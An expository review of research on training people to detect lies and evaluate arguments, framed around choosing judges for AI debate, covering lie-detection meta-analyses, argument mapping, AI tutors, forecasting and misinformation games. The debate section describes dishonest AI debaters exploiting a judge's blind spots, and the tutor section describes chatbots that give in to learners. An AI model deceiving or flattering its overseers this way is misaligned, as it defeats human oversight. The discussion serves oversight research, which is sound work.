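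*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* reports an analysis of more than 45,000 judgements in which each speaker gave several messages. Differences between judges explained less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between messages explained 21%. Judges differed in how often they called a statement a lie, and differed greatly in confidence, but neither made them more accurate. Speakers did not differ reliably in how accurately they were judged. The same person might be transparent in one statement and convincing in the next. This suggests that the large differences between speakers in earlier experiments were partly differences between their messages.

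These results are stronger evidence against natural talent than against training. Adults who had never learned to read would not differ in reading ability, but a teacher could still improve it. The results do show that no one has learned much about spotting lies in strangers from ordinary experience, which varies greatly from person to person.

### Combining cues

The most important reply comes from Hartwig and Bond themselves. Their 2014 paper, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 sets of speakers, with 26,866 messages, for which researchers had used at least two cues to predict who was lying. The average correlation between prediction and truth was 0.52. The average for the best single cue in each study was 0.43, so the other cues added something, but not a lot.

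An equation fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data, so Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would drop to 0.42 on new messages, which is equivalent to 68% correct. That is 14 points above the 54% that people achieve, so lies contain more information than judges extract. It is also close to the 65% ceiling that follows from the 2011 equation. When judges only watch and listen, the evidence seems to limit them to about two-thirds correct.

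Matsumoto and Hwang (2020), in *Clusters of Nonverbal Behavior*, take the 2014 result as evidence that groups of behaviours separate lies from truths better than single behaviours do. They argue that people communicate through the face, voice and body together, so a lie should show in several of them. Humintell, which sells training in this area, hosts the paper on its website.

It is less clear that a person could learn to do what the equations do. As Hartwig and Bond point out, a statistician fits an equation to many statements from similar situations, already knowing which are lies, while a police officer with one suspect has no such data. Levine goes further and argues that the equations are overfitted, meaning that they capture quirks of one set of speakers. Levine expects an equation from one study to do much worse on the speakers in another, because different cues matter each time.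 Hartwig and Bond's 68% doesn't settle this. It is a calculated estimate for new messages, and it adjusts for luck in the sample but not for a change of situation. The 2005 experiments suggest that Levine has a point, since training helped only when the cues came from the tape itself.

Trainers also object that students lying for an experimenter have nothing to lose and so show few signs of lying, whereas real criminals should be frightened and their fear should show. But in the 2014 data, highly motivated lies, most of them told to cover up a crime, were about as easy to predict (0.55) as lies that people had no particular reason to tell well (0.54). Hartwig and Bond suggest that high stakes affect honest people too. An innocent suspect in a police interview also badly wants to be believed, and may look just as nervous as a guilty one. Only 16 of the 144 sets of speakers were highly motivated,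 so the analysis could have missed a modest difference.

### Making liars give more away

If the cues are the problem, it makes sense to look for better ones. Hartwig and Bond recommend that people who need to catch liars learn how to ask questions, rather than how liars behave. In most experiments, nobody challenges the speaker on a detail or knows anything that could contradict the story, and a judge watching a recording can't do either.

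One method is the cognitive approach that some police officers already learn. Vrij and colleagues had people tell their stories in reverse order, on the theory that lying already takes much of a liar's mental effort. Liars who did this showed more signs of lying than liars who told their stories in the normal order, and observers judged the reversed stories more accurately.

Another method is to hold back evidence. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, every suspect touched a briefcase, and the guilty ones also stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by mentioning that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, guilty and innocent suspects alike had a reasonable explanation, such as moving it while looking for something else, and observers couldn't tell them apart. Other interviewers didn't mention the fingerprints and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched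 a briefcase. Innocent suspects had no reason to deny it, but many of the guilty ones did, which contradicted the fingerprint evidence.

In a trial at international airports, Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando trained security agents for two weeks, either to spot suspicious behaviour or to question passengers about their stories, and then sent mock passengers with false stories through the checks. Levine reports that the agents who watched for behaviour caught 3% of them, while those who asked questions caught about two-thirds. The rate of false alarms also matters, because an agent who stopped everybody would catch every mock passenger, but in a busy airport it is hard to explain so wide a gap by greater suspicion alone.

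Better questioning is not reliably this effective, because accuracy under the cognitive approach was only 55% after correction for publication bias. Holding back evidence creates a much clearer cue, but it works only when the interviewer has some evidence and the suspect does not know about it.

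## The case that argument evaluation can be taught

People may be able to learn to judge arguments even if they can't learn to spot liars, because they can check whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion. Suppose a mayor argues that hiring more police must have reduced crime because crime fell afterward. A reader who has learned to look for other causes can see that something else may explain the fall, even without knowing whether the mayor is sincere.

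Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a game in which this kind of checking exposes a liar. Two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player names the animal truthfully and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles on the picture and say what is inside them, and at the end each can show the judge a single pixel. In one round, the honest player points to a dog's floppy ear, and the liar says part of it is a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replies that a cat's head would then have to be where the picture shows bricks. The liar says the cat is behind the bricks. The honest player answers that there would then be an edge at a certain spot, but the colour there is uniform. The liar gives up because the dispute is now about something the judge can check.

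The honest player won most of these games, but Irving and Askell don't put much weight on that. The games were informal, and a judge could win by a trick, such as giving each player 15 seconds to list as many details as possible. A human liar struggles to invent details that fast, so the judge would be detecting a liar rather than weighing the arguments.

### What critical-thinking courses achieve

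Most of the evidence comes from courses in critical thinking, which teach students to analyse and evaluate reasons, among other things. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2008), in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, pooled 117 studies with 20,698 participants and found an average effect of 0.341. The same group's second meta-analysis, published in 2015, covered research from 1930 to 2009. It found an average effect of 0.30, based on 341 effect sizes, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers.

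These averages are no better than the 0.331 that Hauch and colleagues found for lie-detection training, so by effect size alone the two skills look equally teachable. The case for argument evaluation has to rest on how much room is left for improvement. People who only watch and listen to a speaker seem unable to get much beyond two-thirds correct, however good their training. But they could in principle get every question right on a well-made reasoning test, so better reasoning courses could keep producing gains.

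The courses differ in how well they work. The effects in the 2008 meta-analysis had a standard deviation of 0.61, nearly twice their average. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter would be below zero, although some of that spread is due to chance. Abrami and colleagues found that the type of course and its teaching approach explained about a third of the variation.

Weak research methods don't seem to explain the gains. In the first stage of the 2015 analysis, studies that tested a single group before and after a course had an average effect of 0.39. The average was 0.33 in studies that compared groups without assigning students at random, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. So a missing control group inflates the result only a little, and most of the gain remains in randomised experiments.

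The 2015 analysis also compared teaching methods:

| Teaching method | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
| Dialogue | 0.23 | 43 |
| Realistic problems and dialogue | 0.32 | 45 |
| Realistic problems, dialogue and mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |

An effect of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen student who took the course would outscore a randomly chosen student who didn't about 66% of the time. For an effect of 0.30, the figure is 58%. The combined method's advantage is plausible because a mentor can correct a student's particular mistakes. But the estimate is based on only 19 effects, and schools that can afford mentors may differ from other schools in many ways.

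Students also gained 0.57 on tests of critical thinking about the subject of their course, compared with 0.30 on general tests. The lower figure is the better guide for training debate judges, who would have to deal with subjects they hadn't studied. (Whether gains in critical thinking reach other subjects at all is a separate question.)

It is less clear whether teachers should explain the principles of good reasoning. Abrami and colleagues concluded in 2008 that teachers must make critical thinking an explicit aim. In their 2015 review, however, courses that taught the principles openly did about as well as courses that taught them through a subject without naming them. Courses that taught general principles and then applied them to a subject did best (an effect size of 0.38), but Clearing House Unterricht notes that the differences were small.

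Longer courses did no better. The average effect was 0.66 for training that lasted between an hour and two days, 0.27 for a one-semester course and 0.23 for anything longer. The differences between these averages could be due to chance, and only 13 effects came from the shortest courses. Short courses may also teach something close to what is on the test, and researchers usually test students soon afterwards, while the lesson is fresh.

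### What students gain from college anyway

*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), a meta-analysis by Huber and Kuncel, concluded that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education. Efforts to teach critical thinking across the curriculum did not necessarily lead to larger gains in the long run.

Others have found much smaller gains. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that the sociologists Arum and Roksa followed more than 2,300 American students and found an average gain of only 0.18 standard deviations over two years. At least 45% of the students showed no statistically significant improvement. A meta-analysis by Alvarez found a faster gain, about 0.11 standard deviations in one semester.

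We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement is due to college, because young people who don't go to college also grow older and more experienced. But the weak results of curriculum-wide programmes are a problem for the view that argument evaluation can be taught. They may be weak because a course only speeds up learning that would have happened anyway, so other students catch up by graduation. It may also be that colleges that try to put critical thinking into every course give students very little practice in any of them.

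### Argument mapping

Argument mapping gives students much more practice of one kind. The student turns a written argument into a diagram that shows which claims support which. Take this short text:

> The council should close the old bridge to lorries. Engineers have found cracks in two of its supports. The lorries also keep people awake at night. Shopkeepers say a ban would stop their deliveries, but their suppliers use the main road.

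The student first finds the conclusion, that the council should close the bridge to lorries, and puts it in a box at the top. The student then puts the reason, that the bridge has cracks, under a bracket labelled "because" below the conclusion.

The student then asks whether the cracks alone are a reason to ban lorries. They are only if lorries strain the supports more than cars do. This isn't in the text, so the student adds it in a box with a dashed border, which marks an unstated assumption. The box goes under the same bracket as the cracks, because neither claim supports the ban without the other. The student puts the noise under a separate "because" bracket, since it would be a reason for a ban even if the bridge were sound.

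The shopkeepers' complaint goes under a bracket labelled "however", and the point about the main road goes under a second "however" bracket attached to the complaint. The point about the main road answers the complaint but isn't a reason for a ban, which is easy to miss in the original paragraph. Similarly, in the debate about Alaska and Bali, the faster passport service removes an objection to Bali but isn't a reason to go there.

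The finished map also shows which arguments would fail if one of the claims were false. If an engineer showed that lorries put no extra strain on the supports, the argument from the cracks would fail, but the argument from the noise would be unaffected.

Van Gelder, who advocates argument mapping, pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses that used it. The average gain was about 0.7. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors, it was 0.85. The studies had no control groups, so van Gelder subtracted the 0.11 that students gain in an ordinary semester, which lowers the overall average to about 0.6. That would be nearly twice the average for critical-thinking courses in general.

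In two of the courses, students' scores on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test rose by about 20%, an effect of 0.87. On the same test, a smaller effect of 0.30 would be a rise of about 7%, enough to take a student from 20 correct answers to 21 or 22.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, give a reason to doubt the size of these gains. Most earlier mapping studies used the California test, whose two forms differ in difficulty and share some questions. In recent studies where students took both this test and logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, the gain on the law school questions was a third as large. If that were true of all of van Gelder's studies, the average gain of 0.7 would fall below 0.25.

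Cullen and colleagues used the law school questions in a study at Princeton University. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in argument mapping. They worked in groups of two or three on passages from professional philosophers, and instructors helped them but rarely explained the readings. They also spent five and a half hours a week on exercises and revised their drafts after getting comments. With a three-hour class each week, the students did about 100 hours of work.

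The students answered one set of law school questions before the seminar and another set afterwards, and the researchers varied which set came first. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time. A comparison group of 56 Princeton students improved by only 0.5, which could have been chance.

Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.71, but that figure isn't directly comparable with most of those above because it divides the difference by the spread in students' improvement, not the spread in their scores. The spread in scores was larger, and using it would give an effect of about 0.5. The seminar students had also started 1.5 questions behind, and people with low scores tend to gain more on a second test. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell to 1.5 questions, or just under 0.4 standard deviations. That is about 6 percentage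 points on a section of the real exam, which has about 25 questions.

For their comparison group, Cullen and colleagues mainly sought students who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place, so the two groups probably had similar interests. Their test scores and intended subjects were also similar. This made the comparison better than most, although students were not randomly assigned to the seminar.

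The researchers also compared essays on the same topics by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know who wrote them gave the seminar students higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding. The overall effect was 0.87, but with only 15 seminar essays, it could plausibly be between 0.26 and 1.48.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the seminar students may have improved because of the diagrams, the hours of practice or the feedback. The comparison students had no training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams. For someone who only wants people to judge arguments better, the cause matters less than the effort required, and 100 hours of closely supervised work is a lot for a gain of 6 percentage points.

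Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument diagrams in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which compared results without fully random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies also measured success in too many different ways for the reviewers to reach a firm conclusion. A trial in Uganda on judging health claims shows that large randomised trials of related teaching are possible, but researchers have rarely run them on argument mapping.

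### Shorter courses on specific skills

A few researchers have tried to teach parts of the skill in about an hour. Wertgen, Münchow and colleagues (2025), in *Lasting benefits of a web-based training in understanding informal arguments*, gave students a 45-minute online lesson in how arguments fit together. The trained students understood the structure of arguments better than a control group that had done a different activity, and they kept their gains four weeks later. But of the 100 students who began the study, 88 took the test after the training and only 31 took the one four weeks later. Motivated students had learned more, so if they were the ones who stayed, the later result is too optimistic.

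Students with weak skills gained the most in this study. In an earlier experiment with a similar lesson, Richter, von der Mühlen and Schmid found that high achievers gained most. The training helped with complicated arguments and with finding the warrant, the assumption that connects a reason to a conclusion, but it didn't help all students or with all types of argument. In the bridge example, the warrant is that lorries strain the supports more than cars do. Training ordinary judges makes sense if Wertgen and colleagues are right about who benefits, but if the earlier result is right, it would be better to pick people who are already good and train them further.

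Both experiments were mainly about understanding an argument's structure. A reader can identify the reason, warrant and conclusion and still accept a false warrant.

Teaching people about rationality in general seems to do little for argument evaluation. In *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, an April 2026 conference paper, 149 students took a short course on either common biases, with eight practice tasks and detailed feedback, or a method for reading textbooks. A week later, the students who had learned about biases were better than the other group at rational thinking, by about 0.46 standard deviations, but no better at evaluating arguments. Both groups had improved on the argument evaluation test, perhaps because they had taken it before.

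A study of this size could have missed an advantage of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, but early results from a second experiment, with 108 students, were the same. The result is surprising because students who were better at rational thinking before the course also tended to be better at evaluating arguments (a correlation of 0.30). Training in one skill does not seem to improve the other, even though the two are related. The researchers recommend teaching argument structure and common fallacies directly.

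### AI tutors

Good feedback on arguments requires a skilled teacher, and van Gelder names the shortage of such teachers as a major obstacle to argument mapping. AI tutors could remove that obstacle if they taught well.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor called LFTutor that debates with a learner who believes a bad argument, such as that a candidate is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals. LFTutor breaks the learner's reply into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them, then looks for the weakest part. If the learner has given no evidence, the tutor asks for some. If the assumption is doubtful, the tutor questions it, perhaps by asking when the friend's behaviour has ever affected the candidate's work. It refutes the argument outright only if the learner's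 argument is complete. A second AI model checks that each of the tutor's replies follows the chosen approach.

Ordinary chatbots can be poor at this because they give in. Shi and colleagues first tested the tutors on an AI model playing the learner. With only a simple instruction to teach, the 2024 model GPT-4o held its position in fewer than 9% of conversations, compared with 88% when it ran as LFTutor. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the gap may now be smaller.

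Twenty people then debated with both tutors. They rated LFTutor higher on eight of nine measures, including helpfulness, where it averaged 4.15 out of 5 and the plain chatbot averaged 3.35. But Shi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at recognising fallacies, and people can enjoy a lesson without learning much from it.

MIT Media Lab researchers tested whether 67 people learned from using an AI chatbot to detect misinformation in three sessions over four weeks. The chatbot helped while they used it, but they didn't necessarily get better at detecting misinformation on their own, and some got worse the more they used it. The chatbot was a general-purpose assistant, so a tutor that makes learners do the reasoning themselves might work better. Nobody has yet shown this for fallacies in a trial of any size.

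### From superforecasters to superjudges

The most encouraging precedent for training judges comes from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, volunteers estimated the probability of world events, and researchers scored the estimates once they knew the outcomes. Some amateurs beat their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, unlike the apparent experts in lie detection.

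The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probability. Tetlock's team reported that the course took less than an hour and reduced forecasters' error scores by 6% to 11%. The error score is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event that happens as 1. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens has an error of 0.3 squared, or 0.09. A forecast of about 71.5% would have cut this error by 10%. The gain is small, but the course was short, and Irving and Askell note that trained forecasters were still doing better one to two years later.

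Irving and Askell base their proposal to find or train "superjudges" on the precedent of superforecasters, who owed their success partly to habits of thought that other people could learn. Superforecasters improved with careful practice and did better still in teams. Irving and Askell mention practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping as possible methods for judges.

Irving and Askell suspect that debate might fail when judges are below some threshold of ability. For example, if a judge is biased but willing to listen, the honest debater can win by pointing out the bias so that the judge corrects for it. But if a judge with the same bias dismisses any criticism of a favourite source, the dishonest debater only has to quote that source to win. Since AI debaters learn whatever wins, a modest difference between judges could produce very different systems.

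Voting works in a similar way. If 11 judges make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell suggest teams as one way to get better judges, but a team only helps if its members are already better than chance on the question. The judges' mistakes would also no longer be independent if an AI system had learned a weakness they all share.

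Irving and Askell acknowledge that the threshold may not be sharp. There may be a wide middle range in which debate is only sometimes reliable. The threshold may also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many. If Irving and Askell are right that a threshold exists, the value of training depends on where people start. An improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would make little difference to judges far above or far below the threshold, but it could lift those just under it over the threshold.

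The comparison with forecasting is weaker than it looks, because forecasters eventually find out what happened. The Good Judgment Project could identify superforecasters only by checking their forecasts against those outcomes. Developers would have to choose and train judges on questions with known answers, then trust the skill to carry over to the questions that debate is meant for. Irving and Askell say that debate can't be trusted unless the skill carries over. They think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer to new subjects better than expert knowledge does, but they had no evidence of this from debates.

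Forecasters also don't face an opponent who is trying to fool them. Governments may hide their plans, but they don't choose their actions to exploit one volunteer's habits of reasoning, as a debater trained against a particular judge can. Suppose a judge recognises 19 out of 20 common fallacies. The judge would score 95% on an ordinary critical-thinking test with equal numbers of each, but a dishonest AI debater would learn to use the one the judge misses every time. The judge's only protection would be the honest debater, who can explain what is wrong with the argument. So a superjudge must be able to recognise a flaw when somebody points it out, even while the other side denies it, but may not need to find every flaw alone. Critical-thinking tests don't measure this ability, because test-takers read each argument without anyone to help or mislead them.

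## Whether training sharpens judgement or only shifts suspicion

Courses on detecting lies and bad arguments teach people to find fault. People who take them will catch more lies, either because they have become better at telling false or weak statements from sound ones or because they just find fault more often, including with honest speakers and good arguments.

### A measure that separates skill from suspicion

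Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish sharper judgement from a shift in suspicion. The theory came out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or static, and could catch more aircraft simply by reporting more blips.

Applied to lying, the theory assumes that each statement gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, which is stronger for some statements than for others. Lies give a slightly stronger impression on average, but there is a lot of overlap. The impressions from lies follow one bell curve and those from truths follow another of the same width. The judge sets a cut-off and calls everything above it a lie. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

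d′ = *z*(share of lies called lies) − *z*(share of truths called lies)

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

The typical untrained judge calls 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies. The *z* values are −0.08 and −0.28, so d′ is about 0.20. Suppose a course makes this judge more suspicious, so that the judge now calls 60% of lies and 52% of truths lies. The *z* values become 0.25 and 0.05, and d′ is still 0.20. Out of 100 lies and 100 truths, the judge catches 13 more lies and disbelieves 13 more truths. A course that taught the judge to catch those extra lies without doubting any more truths would give a very different result:

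| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | 54% |
| After a course that only adds suspicion | 60% | 52% | 0.20 | 54% |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 60% | 39% | 0.53 | 60.5% |

Researchers often report a second number, *c*, to measure the judge's leaning. It is the average of the two *z* values with the sign reversed. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, for example, a positive *c* means that judges tend to believe people, and a negative *c* means that they tend to disbelieve them. The course in suspicion would move *c* from about 0.18 to −0.15.

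Accuracy stays at 54% in the second row only because half of the statements are lies. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on the ability to deceive, explains that when lies and truths are unequal in number, percentage correct mixes skill with a tendency to judge statements as lies or as truths. If 80 out of 100 statements were lies, the course in suspicion would seem to raise accuracy from 50% to 58%, and if 80 were truths, it would seem to lower accuracy from 58% to 50%.

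More suspicion can still be useful. A guard at a nuclear plant might reasonably accept many false alarms to catch one more intruder. But the plant's managers could probably get the same result by telling the guard to be more suspicious, without paying for a course.

### Lies and truths in the training studies

Only 11 of the 30 studies behind the average training effect of 0.331 reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. Across those 11, which had 1,274 judges, Hauch and colleagues found that training raised accuracy on lies by 0.422 standard deviations. It raised accuracy on truths by only 0.060, which could have been chance.

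On a test of ten lies and ten truths where judges' scores differ only by luck, training would raise the typical untrained judge's accuracy from 47% to about 54% on lies and from 61% to about 62% on truths. If training had only added suspicion, the judge's accuracy on truths would have fallen by about seven points.

The result depends on what the trainers taught people to look for. Ten of the 11 studies reported this:

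| What the course taught | Studies | Effect on lie accuracy | Effect on truth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying | 6 | 0.550 | −0.050 |
| Signs of truth | 4 | 0.246 | 0.784 |

On the same imaginary test, a judge who took a course on signs of lying would correctly identify about 56% of lies and 60% of truths. After a course on signs of truth, the judge would correctly identify about 51% of lies and 73% of truths. The second result fits the experiment by Santarcangelo and colleagues, in which verbal training helped almost entirely with truths.

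Both kinds of training seem to change how suspicious people are as well as how skilled they are. Hauch and colleagues cite two 2009 experiments in which Masip and three colleagues taught some people worthless signs of lying and others worthless signs of truth. The first group became much more likely to call statements lies and the second to call them true, while untrained people didn't change. Trainers can apparently shift people's judgements in either direction without teaching them anything valid.

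We can't calculate d′ from Hauch's averages, because it depends on how many lies and truths the same judges called lies, and most of the studies didn't report enough to work this out. The averages also hide large differences between studies. Truth accuracy rose significantly in six of the 11 studies and fell significantly in three, so some courses may have taught mostly suspicion while others taught real skill. All the courses on signs of truth taught verbal content cues, which are better than most cues. Their large effect on truth accuracy could come from these cues or from a greater readiness to believe people, so Hauch and colleagues advise caution about it.

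The overall effect of 0.331 is better evidence that people learned something than the lie accuracy figure of 0.422, which includes any suspicion the courses added. Most of the studies used equal numbers of lies and truths, and with that mix a change in suspicion hardly affects the percentage correct when people discriminate as poorly as they usually do.

### Trained investigators

Training that adds suspicion could do the most harm in policing, because an officer who wrongly decides that a suspect is lying may interrogate an innocent person. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, reviewed earlier research and found that training and experience made people more likely to judge that someone was lying, but no better at telling lies from truth. They called this "investigator bias". Their review included only two studies of training and four of experience.

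Meissner and Kassin then ran their own study with 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 students trained in detecting deception, and 20 untrained students. Each person watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime. The people with more training and experience called more of the suspects liars. The investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate.

When a suspect denies a crime, an investigator who suspects lies and one who presumes guilt would both disbelieve the denial. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) separated these two tendencies by using confessions. They recorded prison inmates either confessing to their own crime or making up a confession to another inmate's crime. An investigator who suspects lies should doubt these confessions, while one who presumes guilt should believe them.

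The 57 investigators accepted 67% of the false confessions, compared with 46% for the 61 students. Both groups accepted nearly the same share of the true confessions (64% for investigators and 63% for students), so the investigators were presuming guilt. They were also less accurate, judging 48% of the confessions correctly compared with the students' 59%. Calculated from the average acceptance rates, d′, which measures the ability to tell true confessions from false ones, is about 0.43 for the students and slightly below zero for the investigators.

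Among the investigators, the 33 who had taken a course in interviewing or detecting deception were more inclined to believe the confessions than the other 24, but the two groups did not reliably differ in accuracy. This is weak evidence about the courses, because officers were not randomly assigned to them. Officers who already presume guilt may be more likely to take such a course, or to work in units that require one.

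Kassin and colleagues then told a new group of 20 investigators and 21 students that exactly half of the confessions were true. This instruction almost eliminated the investigators' bias. They called 51.5% of the confessions true, down from about 65% without the instruction. But they were right only 48.5% of the time, which was no better than guessing, though better than the 42% that investigators had scored on the same videos without the instruction. They were also still more confident than the students.

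Interview methods can shift suspicion too. In the experiment by Vrij and colleagues, lies were easier to spot when people told their stories in reverse order. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* tested the method on lies about people's plans. Observers said "lie" more often, but they were no better at telling lies from truths than when the stories were told in the normal order.

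### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

The longest argument about skill and suspicion concerns online games that teach people to recognise fake news. In *Bad News*, which has been played more than a million times, the player spends about 15 minutes building a following as a fake-news publisher and learns six techniques, such as impersonation and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers call this inoculation, because a small dose of manipulation is supposed to protect people against more of it later. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, takes the same approach to misinformation about COVID-19.

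The designers tested the games by asking people to rate news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. People trusted fake items less afterwards, and the designers concluded that the games worked. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five of the papers reporting these tests to check whether ratings of the true items had also changed.

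They measured discrimination with the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that someone rates a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike d′, it doesn't assume that impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Their bias score runs from −1 for someone who trusts everything to 1 for someone who trusts nothing. Some of the results were:

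| Group | People | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News* players, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Tetris* players, 2020 | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players, 2021 | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

The 2019 study seems to show a small improvement in discrimination, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the choice of news items produced it. The only two true items were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. People had heard both many times and rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before playing. The fake items were less obvious, such as a report that a pay dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*. A game that made people doubt everything would lower their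 ratings of the fake items but barely change their ratings of the true ones, so their discrimination would appear to improve.

The 2020 study used true items about as obscure as the fake ones. The game *Bad News* made people more suspicious of both, and the change in their ability to tell them apart was too small to distinguish from zero. The original paper had left out the true items and reported only that trust in the fake ones fell. Four teams later repeated this experiment with more true items, and each found that the game reduced belief in true items as much as in fake ones, or nearly as much.

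Modirrousta-Galian and Higham have stronger evidence that suspicion increased than that discrimination didn't improve. Most of the changes in discrimination were slightly upward, and a study of 96 people could easily miss a small gain. But the control group in the 2021 study improved almost as much as the *Go Viral!* players, so practice with the test may explain part of these gains.

### The reply from the games' designers

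Some of the designers accepted that their games might make people too sceptical, and tried to correct this. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added a short exercise after the game. In their first experiment, all participants played *Bad News* and then rated new posts. Half the participants also named the technique each post used, if any, and then learned whether they had rated the post correctly and which technique it contained.

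A week later, the people who had done the exercise were better at recognising both fake and real news than those who had only played the game. A second laboratory experiment also found a benefit from feedback. Leder and colleagues then added exercises to the public versions of *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*, and collected four more datasets. Players distinguished real from fake news better with the exercise than without it, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. Suspicion alone would have made them recognise less of it, so this is good evidence that their skill improved. An analysis using signal detection theory supported this conclusion.

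The two laboratory experiments had 191 and 321 participants. The four public tests were larger, but Leder and colleagues couldn't assign players at random and instead compared people who played at different times. All six experiments compared the game plus feedback with the game alone. They show that feedback adds something to the game, but people might have learned just as much from the feedback exercise alone.

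*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) is a later and larger reanalysis, covering 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos improved discrimination and did not make people more suspicious in general. The larger sample could reveal a gain that the smaller studies would have missed, but it doesn't explain why this reanalysis found no added suspicion when the earlier reanalysis and the four repeat experiments did.

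In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford finds the new analysis fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't help. Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, from outside the group, which found that such training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones. The games can probably teach people to recognise the kind of fake item their designers write. It is much less certain that they help with ordinary news, and a game without feedback may make people doubt true stories as well.

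### What a trial has to report

A trial should report the share of lies and the share of truths that judges called lies, separately for trained and untrained judges, and the number of lies and truths in the test. Readers can then calculate d′.

Researchers should also calculate d′ and *c* for each judge and compare the groups, with a margin of error. On a short test, a judge may catch every lie, which makes the *z* value infinite. To avoid this, researchers usually add half a judgement to the number of statements called lies and one to the total before calculating the share.

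The lies and truths also need to be about equally hard for untrained people to judge. Otherwise a trial can repeat the problem with Brexit and the border wall, and even a correct calculation of discrimination will be misleading. Researchers can check this by reporting how untrained judges rated each statement.

Finally, the trial needs enough judges. On a test of eight lies and eight truths, chance gives one judge's d′ a standard deviation of about 0.6, three times the typical d′ of 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 54% to 58%, researchers would need about 150 trained and 150 untrained judges. The 30 studies that Hauch and colleagues pooled averaged about 120 people each, including both trained and untrained judges.

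Sharper judgement is easier to distinguish from greater suspicion in trials that train debate judges. A judge who has to choose between two debaters can't reject both, so becoming more suspicious of everyone won't change the score. It will change the score in consultancy, where the judge hears only one expert. A more suspicious judge would reject more wrong answers and more right ones, so researchers need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

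## Whether being told the right answer helps

The simplest way to train judges is to let them practise and tell them after each verdict whether they were right. People who judge honesty for a living seldom get this feedback at work, because an officer who disbelieves a suspect may never learn what happened. Vrij, Granhag and Porter, in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, count poor feedback among the reasons people don't learn from their mistakes. If poor feedback is the main obstacle, outcome feedback should help even without any teaching about cues.

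### How feedback might help

Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000), in *Truth, lies, and videotape*, suggested two ways feedback could improve accuracy. People might learn which cues actually accompany lying, perhaps without being aware of it, or they might judge more carefully because somebody is marking every answer. The difference matters to anyone paying for a course, because people can remember a cue after the feedback stops but may not keep taking extra care.

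Feedback also shows people how common lies are. Judges who believe nearly everyone will keep hearing that they have missed a lie, and may start to disbelieve people more often. That would make them more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truths.

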